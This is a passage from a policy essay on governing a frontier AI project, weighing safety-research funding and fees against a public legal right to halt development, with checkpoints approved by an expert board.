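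The model's probabilities are assumptions, not forecasts. It also has no contract, since a regulator sets the shares and a single lab obeys. In practice the lab could label capability work as safety research, and Gan acknowledges that outsiders find it hard to tell the two apart. The most useful lesson for a contract is that the project should pay for safety research from the start rather than wait for a trigger, because safety knowledge gained early reduces every later danger.

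### A public right to stop

Some people would argue that the focus on fees is misplaced, and that a project mainly needs a public body with the legal power to stop the work. Company leaders usually make that decision now. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The Rupture Brief points out that OpenAI's recent essays on limits name no outside verifier or government overseer. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, given that OpenAI stopped training twice in one year, but OpenAI can still change the limits it sets for itself.

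A public right to order a pause would work even on a lab that doesn't believe there is a danger. Suppose such a lab expects to gain $500 million by finishing three months earlier. The buyer would have to offer more than $500 million to persuade it to pause, but ordering the pause would cost the buyer only the $90 million in standing costs plus whatever fee the contract protects. If the power came from a law or treaty, it could also cover rivals outside the project.

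But a government may not want to use the power. When OpenAI paused in September, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. The buyers at wartime Hanford and on Apollo were in a hurry too. A government can also use the power arbitrarily. According to Nolan, the Trump administration restricted or delayed models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the two months before the staff statement, with few published rules.

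Stopping should therefore be easy and restarting hard, and neither decision should depend on the people responsible for delivery. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the president order an immediate halt, but would have Congress give the expert board authority to approve key decisions. The board would need a supermajority to let a model pass each checkpoint, such as the start of training or the model's first use inside the project. Members of an international project could give a similar board its powers by treaty. OpenAI has itself suggested an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder.

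If a project could have only one of these protections, it should choose the right to stop, because no realistic fee would outweigh what a frontier lab might gain by continuing. But the board would learn about most dangers from people inside the lab, who are likely to speak up sooner if a three-month stop will not cost their employer $90 million.
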